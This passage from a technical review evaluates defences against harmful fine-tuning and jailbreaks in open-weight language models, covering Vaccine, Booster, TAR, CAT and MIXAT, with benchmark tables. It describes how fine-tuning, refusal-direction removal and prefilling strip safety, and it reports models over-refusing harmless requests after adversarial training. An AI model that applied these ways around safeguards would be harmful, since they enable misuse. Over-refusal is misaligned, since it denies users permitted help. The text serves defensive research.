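| Share of harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | RepNoise | TAR | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 26.6% | 19.2% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 50.9% | 35.7% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
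| 40% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

Liu and colleagues set up the safety training differently, so all their models gave almost no harmful answers after fine-tuning on clean data. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, but their experiment is a better test because the models were safer to begin with. T-Vaccine did best at every share of harmful data above zero, but its model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of harmful requests when 20% of the data was harmful, and to nearly half when 40% was.

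T-Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine varied across models. With 10% harmful data, Gemma 2 2B had a harmful score of 25.6% with T-Vaccine and 34.1% with Vaccine. On Vicuna 7B and Qwen2 7B, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. Ordinary safety training already gave Qwen2 a score of 2.6%, about the same as Vaccine's 2.7% and T-Vaccine's 2.4%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing which layers to shift. T-Vaccine both shifts and trains fewer layers, and training fewer layers could itself change how well safe answers survive fine-tuning. Running T-Vaccine's layer selection without shifts would separate the two effects.

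### Combining Vaccine with Booster

Booster, another method from 2024, perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It computes the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful answers, takes a small trial step in the direction an attacker's training would take, and computes the gradient again at the new weights, giving $\tilde g_h$. It then restores the weights and updates them with

$$g=g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h)$$

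where $g_s$ is the ordinary gradient on safe answers and λ sets the strength of the added term. This term penalises the progress the attacker would have made. If the trial step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6, Booster looks for weights from which the same step would lower it by less than 0.4.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods by computing $g_s$ under Vaccine's shifts. The combined version, VaccineBooster, gives each layer a shift of length ρ, whereas the original Vaccine's shifts have a joint length of ρ across all layers. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, VaccineBooster's joint length is 2 × √32, or about 11.3, which is more than five times the original's.

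Llama 2 7B was trained with each method and then fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples. The table shows how many of ten harmful requests the model refused and a score from OpenAI's moderation service, where lower means safer.

| Safety training | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
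| VaccineBooster | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, repeated run | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that shifting activations makes the content of answers safer, while Booster preserves explicit refusals. The first claim has some support, since raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221. The second rests on a difference of three refusals, which they acknowledge is not statistically significant and which fell to one when they repeated the run. All the models lost at least half of their refusals. None of the models tested had ordinary safety training, so the results do not show how much any of the methods helped.

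### Whether the protection of Vaccine and T-Vaccine lasts

The early experiments gave the model a limited amount of harmful data. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested longer fine-tuning attacks. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned each model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

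In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most of these runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

On Llama 2 at the highest learning rate, the Vaccine model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393. Its average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%, so the attack did not damage the model's general ability. At the same rate, Vaccine made practically no difference on Llama 3.1, where all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

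Zloczower and colleagues used a much heavier attack than the one in the original tests. With a harmful share of 10%, Huang and colleagues showed the model 100 harmful examples 20 times each, or 2,000 presentations over 4,000 updates. Zloczower and colleagues presented harmful examples 27,000 times over 3,375 updates, and their highest learning rate was ten times the original one. The two sets of results are compatible, because Vaccine may slow the damage from a small amount of harmful data and still fail against an attacker who uses a lot of it.

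Consistent with the argument from drift, Zloczower and colleagues explain the failure by saying that Vaccine protects the model within a bounded region around the released weights, and that continued training takes the model out of this region. They did not measure drift, so they did not check whether safety failed when the drift exceeded ρ. They also ran each setting only once, which makes small differences between defences unreliable but can't plausibly explain an increase in all 72 cases.

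*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested T-Vaccine differently. The benchmark subjects a model to nine kinds of tampering, most of them involving fine-tuning. For nearly every kind, it tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. This matters because attackers can tune settings too, and they have little use for a model that complies but can no longer reason.

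T-Vaccine did badly on both safety and usefulness. Before any tampering, it reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of two Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The models often copied a worked example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. After malicious tampering, their average StrongREJECT score was still at least 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the undefended chat version. This gap may partly reflect the damage T-Vaccine did to the models' answers, because the score depends on how useful an answer is.

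The test was somewhat unfair to T-Vaccine. Hossain and colleagues used the original paper's default settings, which T-Vaccine's developers had not tuned for Llama 3. The developers also measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a particular task, so the method may not suit a model that people use directly. Better settings might prevent the collapse in ability, but there is no evidence yet that they would also make the protection last.

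### How other defences fared

TAR and Booster also failed against strong attacks, which suggests that the problem extends beyond methods that shift activations. In the main TamperBench comparison, Booster's average score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on two other models.

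A TAR model released by the method's developers did better, refusing 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before tampering it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24% when a second model graded the answers more leniently.

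These defences can still help against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned each defence against an attack limited to 64 updates, with 2% harmful data. Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Under the full attack, the same tuned models all scored at least 0.82. Such a defence might help a company that controls how long customers can train and screens their data, but a developer who releases the weights can't do either.

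The defences in these two studies did not include RepNoise. Zloczower and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary changes to the attack, such as a new random seed or different training data, could overturn the original conclusions about both RepNoise and TAR.

Of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, only VAA, which perturbs the weights and gives priority to the safety examples the model handles worst, was a partial exception. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate, though Zloczower and colleagues caution that a longer attack might still have succeeded. VAA had also lowered the model's average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack began. On Qwen3 8B, the attack at the highest learning rate raised harmfulness to 0.241 but reduced accuracy from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would leave the attacker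 with a model of little use.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, the second of which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. They used two known attacks that involve no training, removing the model's refusal direction and prefilling the start of its answer. On the largest models, removing the refusal direction was much more effective than prefilling.

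On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack raised the success rate on BeaverTails requests from 2% to 73% for SEAM, from 5% to 26% for TAR, and from 13% to 85% for the undefended model. These figures count a request as broken if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Two tables also give different HarmBench results for TAR, 33% and 77%, for what should be the same search.

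Kuo and colleagues did not test any method that trains against shifted embeddings or activations, so their results are not direct evidence about Vaccine, CAT or LAT. But their explanation probably applies more widely: the defended models still contain the harmful knowledge they acquired in pre-training, and the defence only makes them less likely to use it. CAT and LAT share this weakness, since Yu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction made models trained with either method comply with a substantial share of harmful requests.

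### Do CAT and LAT models stay safe after fine-tuning?

TamperBench directly tests whether LAT, which was designed against jailbreaks, also protects a model from fine-tuning. It includes two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with LAT and the other with ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training. Hossain and colleagues used weights released by each method's developers.

After malicious tampering, these models and two others with different defences refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Training against shifted activations therefore did not measurably increase refusals after tampering, even though both LAT and ReFAT had greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks. The result covers one released model for each method, so other settings might do better, but it is clear evidence that protection against jailbreaks can fail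 to survive a change to the weights.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiments, LAT made forgotten knowledge somewhat harder to recover through retraining. Those experiments tested whether a model had lost particular knowledge, whereas TamperBench tests whether a model will refuse to use knowledge it still has.

None of the fine-tuning studies described here tested a model trained with CAT or CAPO, so how well such models resist harmful fine-tuning is unknown. There are two reasons to expect little resistance. First, CAT shifts only the vectors that enter the first layer, and changes to the weights of later layers can produce activations that no small shift at the input would cause. Second, Vaccine and LAT shift activations in the hidden layers directly, and their protection still did not last.

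CAT's away loss makes harmful answers much less likely than ordinary refusal training does, but a low starting probability does not make an answer hard to relearn. A language model gives each token a raw score, which it then converts into a probability p. When fine-tuning raises the probability of a token, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.5 when p is 50%, and 0.993 when p is 0.7%, roughly the level at which the away loss almost switches off. Fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the answers that CAT has made least likely. How quickly they return would also depend on the rest of the network.

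A proper test would fine-tune a CAT model and its original version on the same data, both harmful and harmless, and count harmful answers to plain requests at several points during training. Harmless data matters because when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct on ordinary book text, its average harmfulness score reached 0.35, so a CAT model could also lose its safety through training that nobody intended to be harmful. The test should also track general ability, because a CAT model that became incoherent would give fewer harmful answers without being safer by design.

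## Computational cost

Counting passes gives an estimate of the compute needed for training. A pass is one run of a single example through the model, either forwards to compute the loss or backwards to compute gradients. An embedding attack of K steps adds K forward and K backward passes for every example it attacks. How much this increases total compute depends on how many examples in each batch the trainer attacks.

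### A cost model

Suppose a batch contains u harmless examples and a harmful ones. Each harmless example needs one forward and one backward pass. Each harmful example needs two of each, because the model reads the request once with the safe answer and once with the harmful one. With the attack included, an update takes

$$N=2\,(u+2a+Ka)$$

passes. Without the attack it would take 2(u + 2a), so the attack multiplies the cost by

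$$1+\frac{Ka}{u+2a}$$

For CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues count 54 harmless and eight harmful examples per batch, with ten attack steps. Each update then takes 300 passes, compared with 140 without the attack, or 2.1 times as many. (Their batches of 64 would hold 56 harmless examples, which hardly changes the result.) CAPO attacks all 64 examples in its batch, so an update takes 1,536 passes instead of 256, or six times as many. The attack on each example is the same in both methods, but the increase is smaller for CAT because most of its batch is harmless data, which it doesn't attack.

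The CAPO count leaves out the original model, whose probabilities are also used in the loss. Computing them takes two more forward passes per example, which adds 8% to the total. Computing the probabilities once and storing them avoids most of this extra work, since neither the original model nor its unperturbed input changes during training.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) takes more compute per example because half of each batch is harmful and the attack runs for 20 steps on Llama 3 8B and 40 on Qwen2.5 14B. By the formula, the attack multiplies the number of passes by 7.7 for Llama and 14.3 for Qwen, not counting the passes for the KL penalty.

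### Where the factor of 299 comes from

R2D2 runs five rounds of GCG per update. Each round uses one forward pass for each of 512 candidate prompts, plus one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. This adds up to 2,570 passes per adversarial example, 128.5 times the 20 passes used by the embedding attack.

The counts and timings in the table come from Xhonneux and colleagues. The passes per update and the share spent on attacks are calculated from their formulas.

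| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacked examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Passes per update | 82,816 | 300 | 1,536 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Share of passes spent on attacks | 99% | 53% | 83% |
| Seconds per update (Mistral-7B, one A100 GPU) | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

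The paper's best-known claim about cost is that continuous training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, and the ratio for CAT is about 708. At one point the paper also gives 299 as the ratio for the attack alone, but the correct ratio is 128.5.

Attacking embeddings instead of text accounts for only part of the 708-fold difference between the totals, because R2D2 also attacked more examples over its whole run (64,000, compared with 6,240 for CAT). If R2D2 kept its own batches and its 2,000 updates but used a ten-step embedding attack, it would need about 2.4 million passes, 68 times fewer than with GCG. The rest of the difference comes from CAT's smaller batches and shorter run.

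The R2D2 total may also be too high. Xhonneux and colleagues took their figure of 32 attacked examples per update from the R2D2 code documentation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe drawing eight prompts at each step. If eight is the number for the whole batch rather than for each GPU, R2D2's total falls to about 42 million passes, and the ratios become 180 for CAT and 76 for CAPO.

### Measured times

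Each R2D2 update took 490 times as long as a CAT update, although it needed only 276 times as many passes. A CAPO update took exactly as long as a CAT update, despite needing five times as many passes. CAPO's examples were shorter, with a limit of 128 tokens instead of 256, but that only partly explains why its updates took no longer.

The number of passes only roughly predicts running time because some passes take longer than others. A long conversation takes longer to process than a short request, and a backward pass that computes gradients for the weights does more work than one that computes them only for the input. A GPU can also process many GCG candidates in parallel, while the steps of an embedding attack must run in sequence. This last difference should make R2D2's passes faster on average, but judging by the timings, they were slower, possibly because a single A100 had to split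 R2D2's large batch into many pieces.

Later measurements of CAT are much slower than 3.2 seconds per update:

| Source of the timing | Model | Hardware | Updates | Whole run | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Mistral-7B | one A100 | 780 | 42 minutes (calculated) | 3.2 s |
| Fu and Wang | Mistral-7B | not listed with the times | 60 | 933 s | 15.6 s (calculated) |
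| *MIXAT* | Zephyr-7B | two A100s | 760 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 31.6 s (calculated) |

Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so model size can't explain a tenfold difference. The whole-run times may include work outside the updates, such as loading data. Dékány and colleagues probably also used their two GPUs inefficiently. Their CAT run needed 47 GB of memory, but each GPU had only 40 GB. If they divided the model's layers between the GPUs, each GPU would have spent part of the time waiting for the other.

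CAT's advantage over R2D2 is much smaller over complete runs. *MIXAT* lists R2D2's developer-reported training time as 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. CAT took about 13 GPU-hours on a model of the same size, so R2D2 used roughly ten times as many, not hundreds of times as many. The comparison is imperfect because two teams ran the methods with different code. But developers pay for GPU-hours rather than passes, so a factor of ten is the safer figure for planning.

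R2D2's reported training time is also evidence that it attacks eight prompts per update rather than 32. The reported time works out to 230 GPU-seconds per update, about a seventh of the 1,567.8 seconds that Xhonneux and colleagues measured. Attacking a quarter as many prompts would account for most of that difference.

### What the later variants cost

Fu and Wang used CAT to train five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 801 to 988 seconds each, and Gemma 2B in 336 seconds. At the same speed, training Mistral-7B for 780 updates instead of 60 would take about 3.4 hours.

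Fu and Wang's variant, ER-CAT, also has to compute the singular values of the embedding matrix. ER-CAT took 1,004 to 1,100 seconds on the five larger models and 457 seconds on Gemma. Fu and Wang call the overhead low, which is fair for Vicuna, where it was 9%, but it reached 25% on Qwen2.5-7B and 36% on Gemma. These percentages are uncertain. Vicuna and Llama 2 7B have the same architecture and vocabulary, so the penalty should add the same time to both, but it added 87 seconds on Vicuna and 166 on Llama 2 7B.

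MIXAT was cheaper than CAT, even though it adds reworded requests to the embedding attack that CAT uses. The table gives the costs that Dékány and colleagues estimated for a full training run. A range means that they ran the method on two types of GPU.

| Model | CAT | LAT | MIXAT | MIXAT + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | $20.0 | $8.3 | $10.6 to $11.2 | $80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | $32.3 | $7.1 | $8.3 to $21.9 | $64.2 |
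| Qwen2.5 14B | $56.7 | $11.3 | $30.2 | $242.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | $113.3 | not trained | $52.7 | not trained |

By the same estimate, R2D2 cost $192 on a 7B model. These amounts are small for any organisation that can train a language model, so the cost of computation alone is unlikely to stop a developer from using CAT or MIXAT on models of this size.

MIXAT was cheaper because it used 300 updates instead of 760. Each MIXAT update on Zephyr took about 48 seconds on two A100s, 1.5 times as long as a CAT update. The reworded requests added less than $1 per run. LAT was the cheapest method because it used only 100 updates, though each took more than twice as long as a MIXAT update on the same type of GPU.

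Including GCG suffixes made MIXAT training take about eight times as long on all three models where the comparison is possible. The paper gives the figure as five times in one passage and eight in another, but its table of training times supports eight. Discrete search therefore took up most of the training time, even though only a tenth of the training examples had a suffix and Dékány and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps instead of the 500 they used in testing.

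DAT requires a lot of computation before training starts. Hu and colleagues selected its 1,600 training prompts from 100,000 candidates. A diffusion model generated all the candidates, the model to be protected answered them, and a judge scored the answers. A developer could reuse the candidates for another model, but would have to generate and score new answers, because the selection depends on which prompts work on that model.

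### Protection against harmful fine-tuning

Vaccine needs an extra forward and backward pass for its shifts, which about doubles the time per update. Huang and colleagues measured 0.73 seconds on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.37 for ordinary safety training. The provider does this training once, however many customers later fine-tune the model, whereas defences that work during fine-tuning add computation to every customer's request.

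In a separate experiment, Vaccine took 1.93 times as long as ordinary training. Huang and colleagues then computed the shifts less often. The second column below is based on the 20,000 updates implied by their training settings.

| Shifts computed | Updates with new shifts | Relative time per update | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary safety training) | 0 | 1 | 59.2% |
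| At every update | 20,000 | 1.93 | 50.4% |
| Every 100 updates | 200 | 1.02 | 51.0% |
| Every 1,000 updates | 20 | 1.004 | 52.0% |
| Every 10,000 updates | 2 | 1.002 | 53.2% |
| Every 20,000 updates | 1 | 1 | 58.8% |

Computing Vaccine's shifts every 100 updates reportedly removed nearly all the extra time and raised the harmful score by only 0.6 points.

The lower rows make the result harder to believe, because the algorithm as printed applies no shifts in the updates between one computation of the shifts and the next. Two shifted updates out of 20,000 would then provide about two thirds of Vaccine's benefit, which is implausible if the benefit comes from training the model to withstand shifts. The code may instead reuse the old shifts until it computes new ones. That would fit the description of the method as searching for shifts less often, and the model would then train under some shift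 at nearly every update.

Chance may also contribute to the gap between 50.4% and 53.2%. Each score comes from 500 answers, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the gap. Repeated runs with shifts every 10,000 updates, some keeping the old shifts and some removing them, would show what causes the gap.

### Memory

The attack's perturbation needs little memory. For a request of 256 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, it has about a million numbers, or 4 MB at 32 bits each. Most of the memory goes to the activations stored for the backward pass. In the *MIXAT* experiments, CAT on Zephyr used 47 GB, although the model's compressed weights take only about 3.5 GB.

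PAP-AT, which trains on reworded requests without an embedding attack, used 43 GB of memory on the same model. On the 14B and 32B Qwen models it used more memory than CAT, probably because its prompts are longer. LAT used 72 GB on Zephyr and 112 GB on Qwen2.5 14B, where CAT used 93 GB.

LoRA and 4-bit weights make these runs possible on one to three GPUs. AdamW, the optimiser that CAT uses, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. For a full model of 7 billion weights, these averages alone would take 56 GB at 32 bits each. With LoRA, AdamW trains only the small added matrices. At rank 8, which Huang and colleagues used for Vaccine, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix instead of 16.8 million. LoRA saves less time than memory because the gradients still pass through every layer.

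Vaccine also adds almost no memory use, raising it on Llama 2 7B from 38.45 to 38.57 GB. T-Vaccine needs less than either amount and, according to Huang and colleagues, can run on a consumer card such as the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer attack steps. With one step instead of ten, CAPO needs 384 passes per update instead of 1,536, and the model still resisted GCG in the one small test of this change. The same change would reduce CAT's passes only from 300 to 156, because many of them are for ordinary training on harmless data.

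A trainer can also reuse each perturbation for several updates, as some users of LAT do. Recomputing CAT's perturbations only every fourth update would reduce the average to 180 passes. The perturbations would be slightly out of date, but much less so than those in the static version of MIXAT.

FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues developed for BERT, saves computation by using the weight gradients that an ordinary PGD attack discards. A backward pass can produce these at the same time as the embedding gradients that the attack needs. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K attack steps and applies the average in one update, so the model also learns from the intermediate perturbations.

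Updating the model with the gradients from every attack step, as FreeLB does, would save little in CAT. CAT's attack steps measure only the probability of the harmful answer, so their gradients could replace the pass for the away loss but not the one for the toward loss, which would reduce the count from 300 to 284. The method would save more if learning from every step let the model reach the same robustness in fewer updates. Xhonneux and colleagues cite FreeLB but keep the attack and the update separate, so their results don't show whether it would.

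Shorter training is the best-tested way to reduce computation. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with CAT on MIXAT's schedule, which goes through the harmful data twice instead of five times and takes less than half the computation. At least one of their seven attacks then succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 67.5% after full training. That is a difference of three requests out of 40, well within the variation between repeated tests.

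None of these methods makes the finished model slower. Once the trainer has merged LoRA's added matrices into the original weights, generating an answer takes as much computation as before. Filters that check prompts or answers add computation to every request, so the more requests the model handles, the less computation adversarial training takes relative to filtering.

### Tuning and testing

A single training run uses a small part of the compute needed to develop a robust model. CAT requires choosing three loss weights, two cut-offs, a radius, a step size and a number of steps. Xhonneux and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect better settings alone to improve the results considerably. They trained seven versions of Gemma to study just two settings of CAPO. In *MIXAT*, comparing how often to use reworded requests required training 21 versions of Zephyr.

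Each version then needs testing, and a serious test can take more compute than the training. A full GCG attack of 500 steps takes about 257,000 passes for one harmful request, more than the 234,000 in an entire CAT training run. Dékány and colleagues estimated that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days per model on one A100. At that rate, their usual 40 requests would take about 24 hours, nearly twice the 13 GPU-hours they used to train Zephyr with CAT.

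Training with embedding attacks avoids discrete search, but evaluation still requires it. Xhonneux and colleagues report that all their experiments together took at least 1,904 GPU-hours on a mix of V100 and A100 cards. That is about as many GPU-hours as 15 full R2D2 runs, although the study's main table lists only seven adversarially trained models of its own.

Researchers save computation by testing less, which is why their samples of harmful requests are so small. Xhonneux and colleagues also limited MMLU to 100 questions per subject. Dékány and colleagues left GCG out of their larger test because of the computation it requires, so their best estimate of CAT's resistance to several attacks excludes GCG, the attack CAT was first designed to withstand.

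## Lost answer quality and refusals of harmless requests

Adversarial training can make a model get more factual questions wrong, write worse answers to open-ended questions, or refuse harmless requests. Researchers measure these losses with different tests, and a small loss on one test is weak evidence that the other losses are small.

### What the tests measure

The knowledge tests are multiple choice. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and random guessing gets about 25% of the answers right. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain easier and harder school science questions, respectively.

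A second language model judges open-ended answers. On MT-Bench, it scores replies to conversational questions out of ten (some studies rescale the scores to 100). The win rates that Fu and Wang used come from AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. A win rate of 50% means the tested model answers as well as text-davinci-003.

Two other tests count refusals of harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote Harmless, a set of 40 innocent requests phrased like the harmful ones in HarmBench. XSTest, which also has a harmful part, contains 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might mistake for dangerous ones. Both scores give the share of these requests that the model does not refuse, regardless of answer quality.

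### Knowledge and answer quality

The table gives scores before and after training in the study that introduced CAT and CAPO. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Model and training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 71.4 → 60.5 | 41.5 → 39.8 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 71.4 → 68.8 | 41.5 → 37.1 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100 → 100 |
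| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 71.1 → 68.2 | 50.5 → 46.5 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 71.1 → 71.6 | 50.5 → 45.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 79.1 → 77.5 | 50.8 → 51.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 74.2 | 52.5 → 48.5 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 66.0 → 65.6 | 41.8 → 40.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

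MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points. This understates the loss a little, because random guessing scores 25%. Mistral-7B's drop from 54.3% to 50.7% removed about an eighth of its score above chance. MT-Bench scores fell further, by 14% on Mistral-7B, 19% on Gemma and 24% on Zephyr. Of the models in the table, Gemma shows the difference between the two benchmarks most clearly, since CAT hardly changed its MMLU score.

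Fine-tuning without the embedding attack can also lower answer quality. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss function but no attack, its MMLU score fell by 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 for full CAPO. On Gemma, the same control lowered MMLU by 0.1 points and raised ARC-Easy by 9.4, while full CAPO lowered both scores. So the attack seems to cause the drop on Gemma, but ordinary fine-tuning could explain all of it on Phi-3-mini.

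The win rates that Fu and Wang measured in 2026 show much larger losses:

| Model | Win rate before CAT | Win rate after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86% | 36.66% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96% | 15.76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.70% | 67.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.99% | 45.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14% | 77.07% |
| Gemma 2B | 63.96% | 41.75% |

All six original models beat text-davinci-003, but four of them lost to it after CAT. Even Llama 2, whose score had barely dropped in the first study, fell 19 points.

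Mistral-7B's drop to 15.76% is hard to compare with its 3.6-point loss on MMLU. Fu and Wang used a later version of the model, and their shorter, looser training should have done less damage. They also trained the embedding layer, which every prompt passes through, and this may have caused some of the drop.

A win rate also combines the effects of bad answers and refusals. If every refusal loses and the model's other answers stay as good as before, a model that refuses a share r of the questions keeps a fraction 1 − r of its old win rate, ignoring the length correction. For refusals alone to explain Mistral-7B's result, it would have to refuse 1 − 15.76/90.96, or 83%, of the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share would be 15%. Fu and Wang did not report refusals, so their results don't show how much each problem contributed.

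The audit in *MIXAT* gives a cleaner comparison because it ran every kind of test on the same trained models. On its six base models, CAT changed MMLU by between −2.8 and +0.3 points. MT-Bench, here out of 100, fell by 5 to 14 points:

| Model | Original | CAT | MIXAT | PAP-AT | LAT with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 61.4 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3 | 65.7 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 67.3 (released), 72.2 (retrained) |
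| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.3 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.4 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 71.6 | not trained |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 52.8 | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 65.3 | not trained |

A model can score higher on knowledge tests after adversarial training even though the quality of its answers has fallen. MIXAT raised Qwen2.5 14B's ARC-Easy score from 83.8% to 86.2% and its ARC-Challenge score from 57.8% to 60.8%, but its MT-Bench score dropped by 23 points.

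### Refusals of harmless requests

The largest losses are on XSTest. The table gives the share of its 250 harmless requests that each model answered in the same audit.

| Model | Original | CAT | MIXAT | PAP-AT | LAT with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 84.4% | 63.6% (released), 84.4% (retrained) |
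| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% | 92.0% | not trained |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 68.8% | 55.2% | 85.2% | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 92.4% | not trained |

The original models answered nearly all the harmless requests, but after CAT they refused between 27% and 58% of them. Mistral-7B's MMLU score rose slightly after CAT, from 52.5% to 52.8%, while the share of XSTest requests it answered fell by 30 percentage points.

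MIXAT looks like an improvement over CAT on the Zephyr model, where most of its development took place, but it answered fewer harmless requests than CAT on four of the other five models. Dékány and colleagues claim that their method has the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That claim is fair for knowledge tests but not for XSTest or MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, MIXAT scored below CAT on every model except Zephyr.

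Even the Zephyr result is uncertain. Three MIXAT models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the requests, and a version trained without 4-bit compression answered about 55%. Every CAT version of Zephyr in the audit answered between 45.6% and 50.8%. MIXAT is therefore probably better than CAT on this model, but the margin could be from a few percentage points to nearly 40.

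XSTest is deliberately difficult, so a model that scores 50% on it may still answer most everyday requests. The released CAT version of Zephyr answered 50.8% of XSTest but 97.5% of the Harmless set. (The first study reports 99% for Harmless, which is not a possible score on 40 requests.) Most of the Harmless requests are very innocent, such as those for a story about a lost puppy, an explanation of photosynthesis and instructions for knitting a scarf. None sounds much more alarming than "Tell me how to kill a linux process".

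The set of 40 harmless requests is also too small to be reliable. CAT versions of Mistral-7B answered all of them in the first study, which would suggest no over-refusal, but 90% in the audit.

### "Tell me a story"

Xhonneux and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training data. The harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands, with openings such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model can therefore separate them from ordinary conversations in the training data quite well by their grammar instead of by how dangerous they are.

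In chats, the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb". When the same two requests came as polite questions beginning "Could you please", it answered both. The same shortcut made the model refuse a harmless request and comply with a harmful one.

The test results on harmless commands support this. R2D2 answered 42.5% of the Harmless set in the first study and 30% in the audit. The bomb example was less typical. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased HarmBench's requests politely, R2D2 gave harmful answers to only 12.5% of them, so its refusals depended on the danger of a request as well as its grammar.

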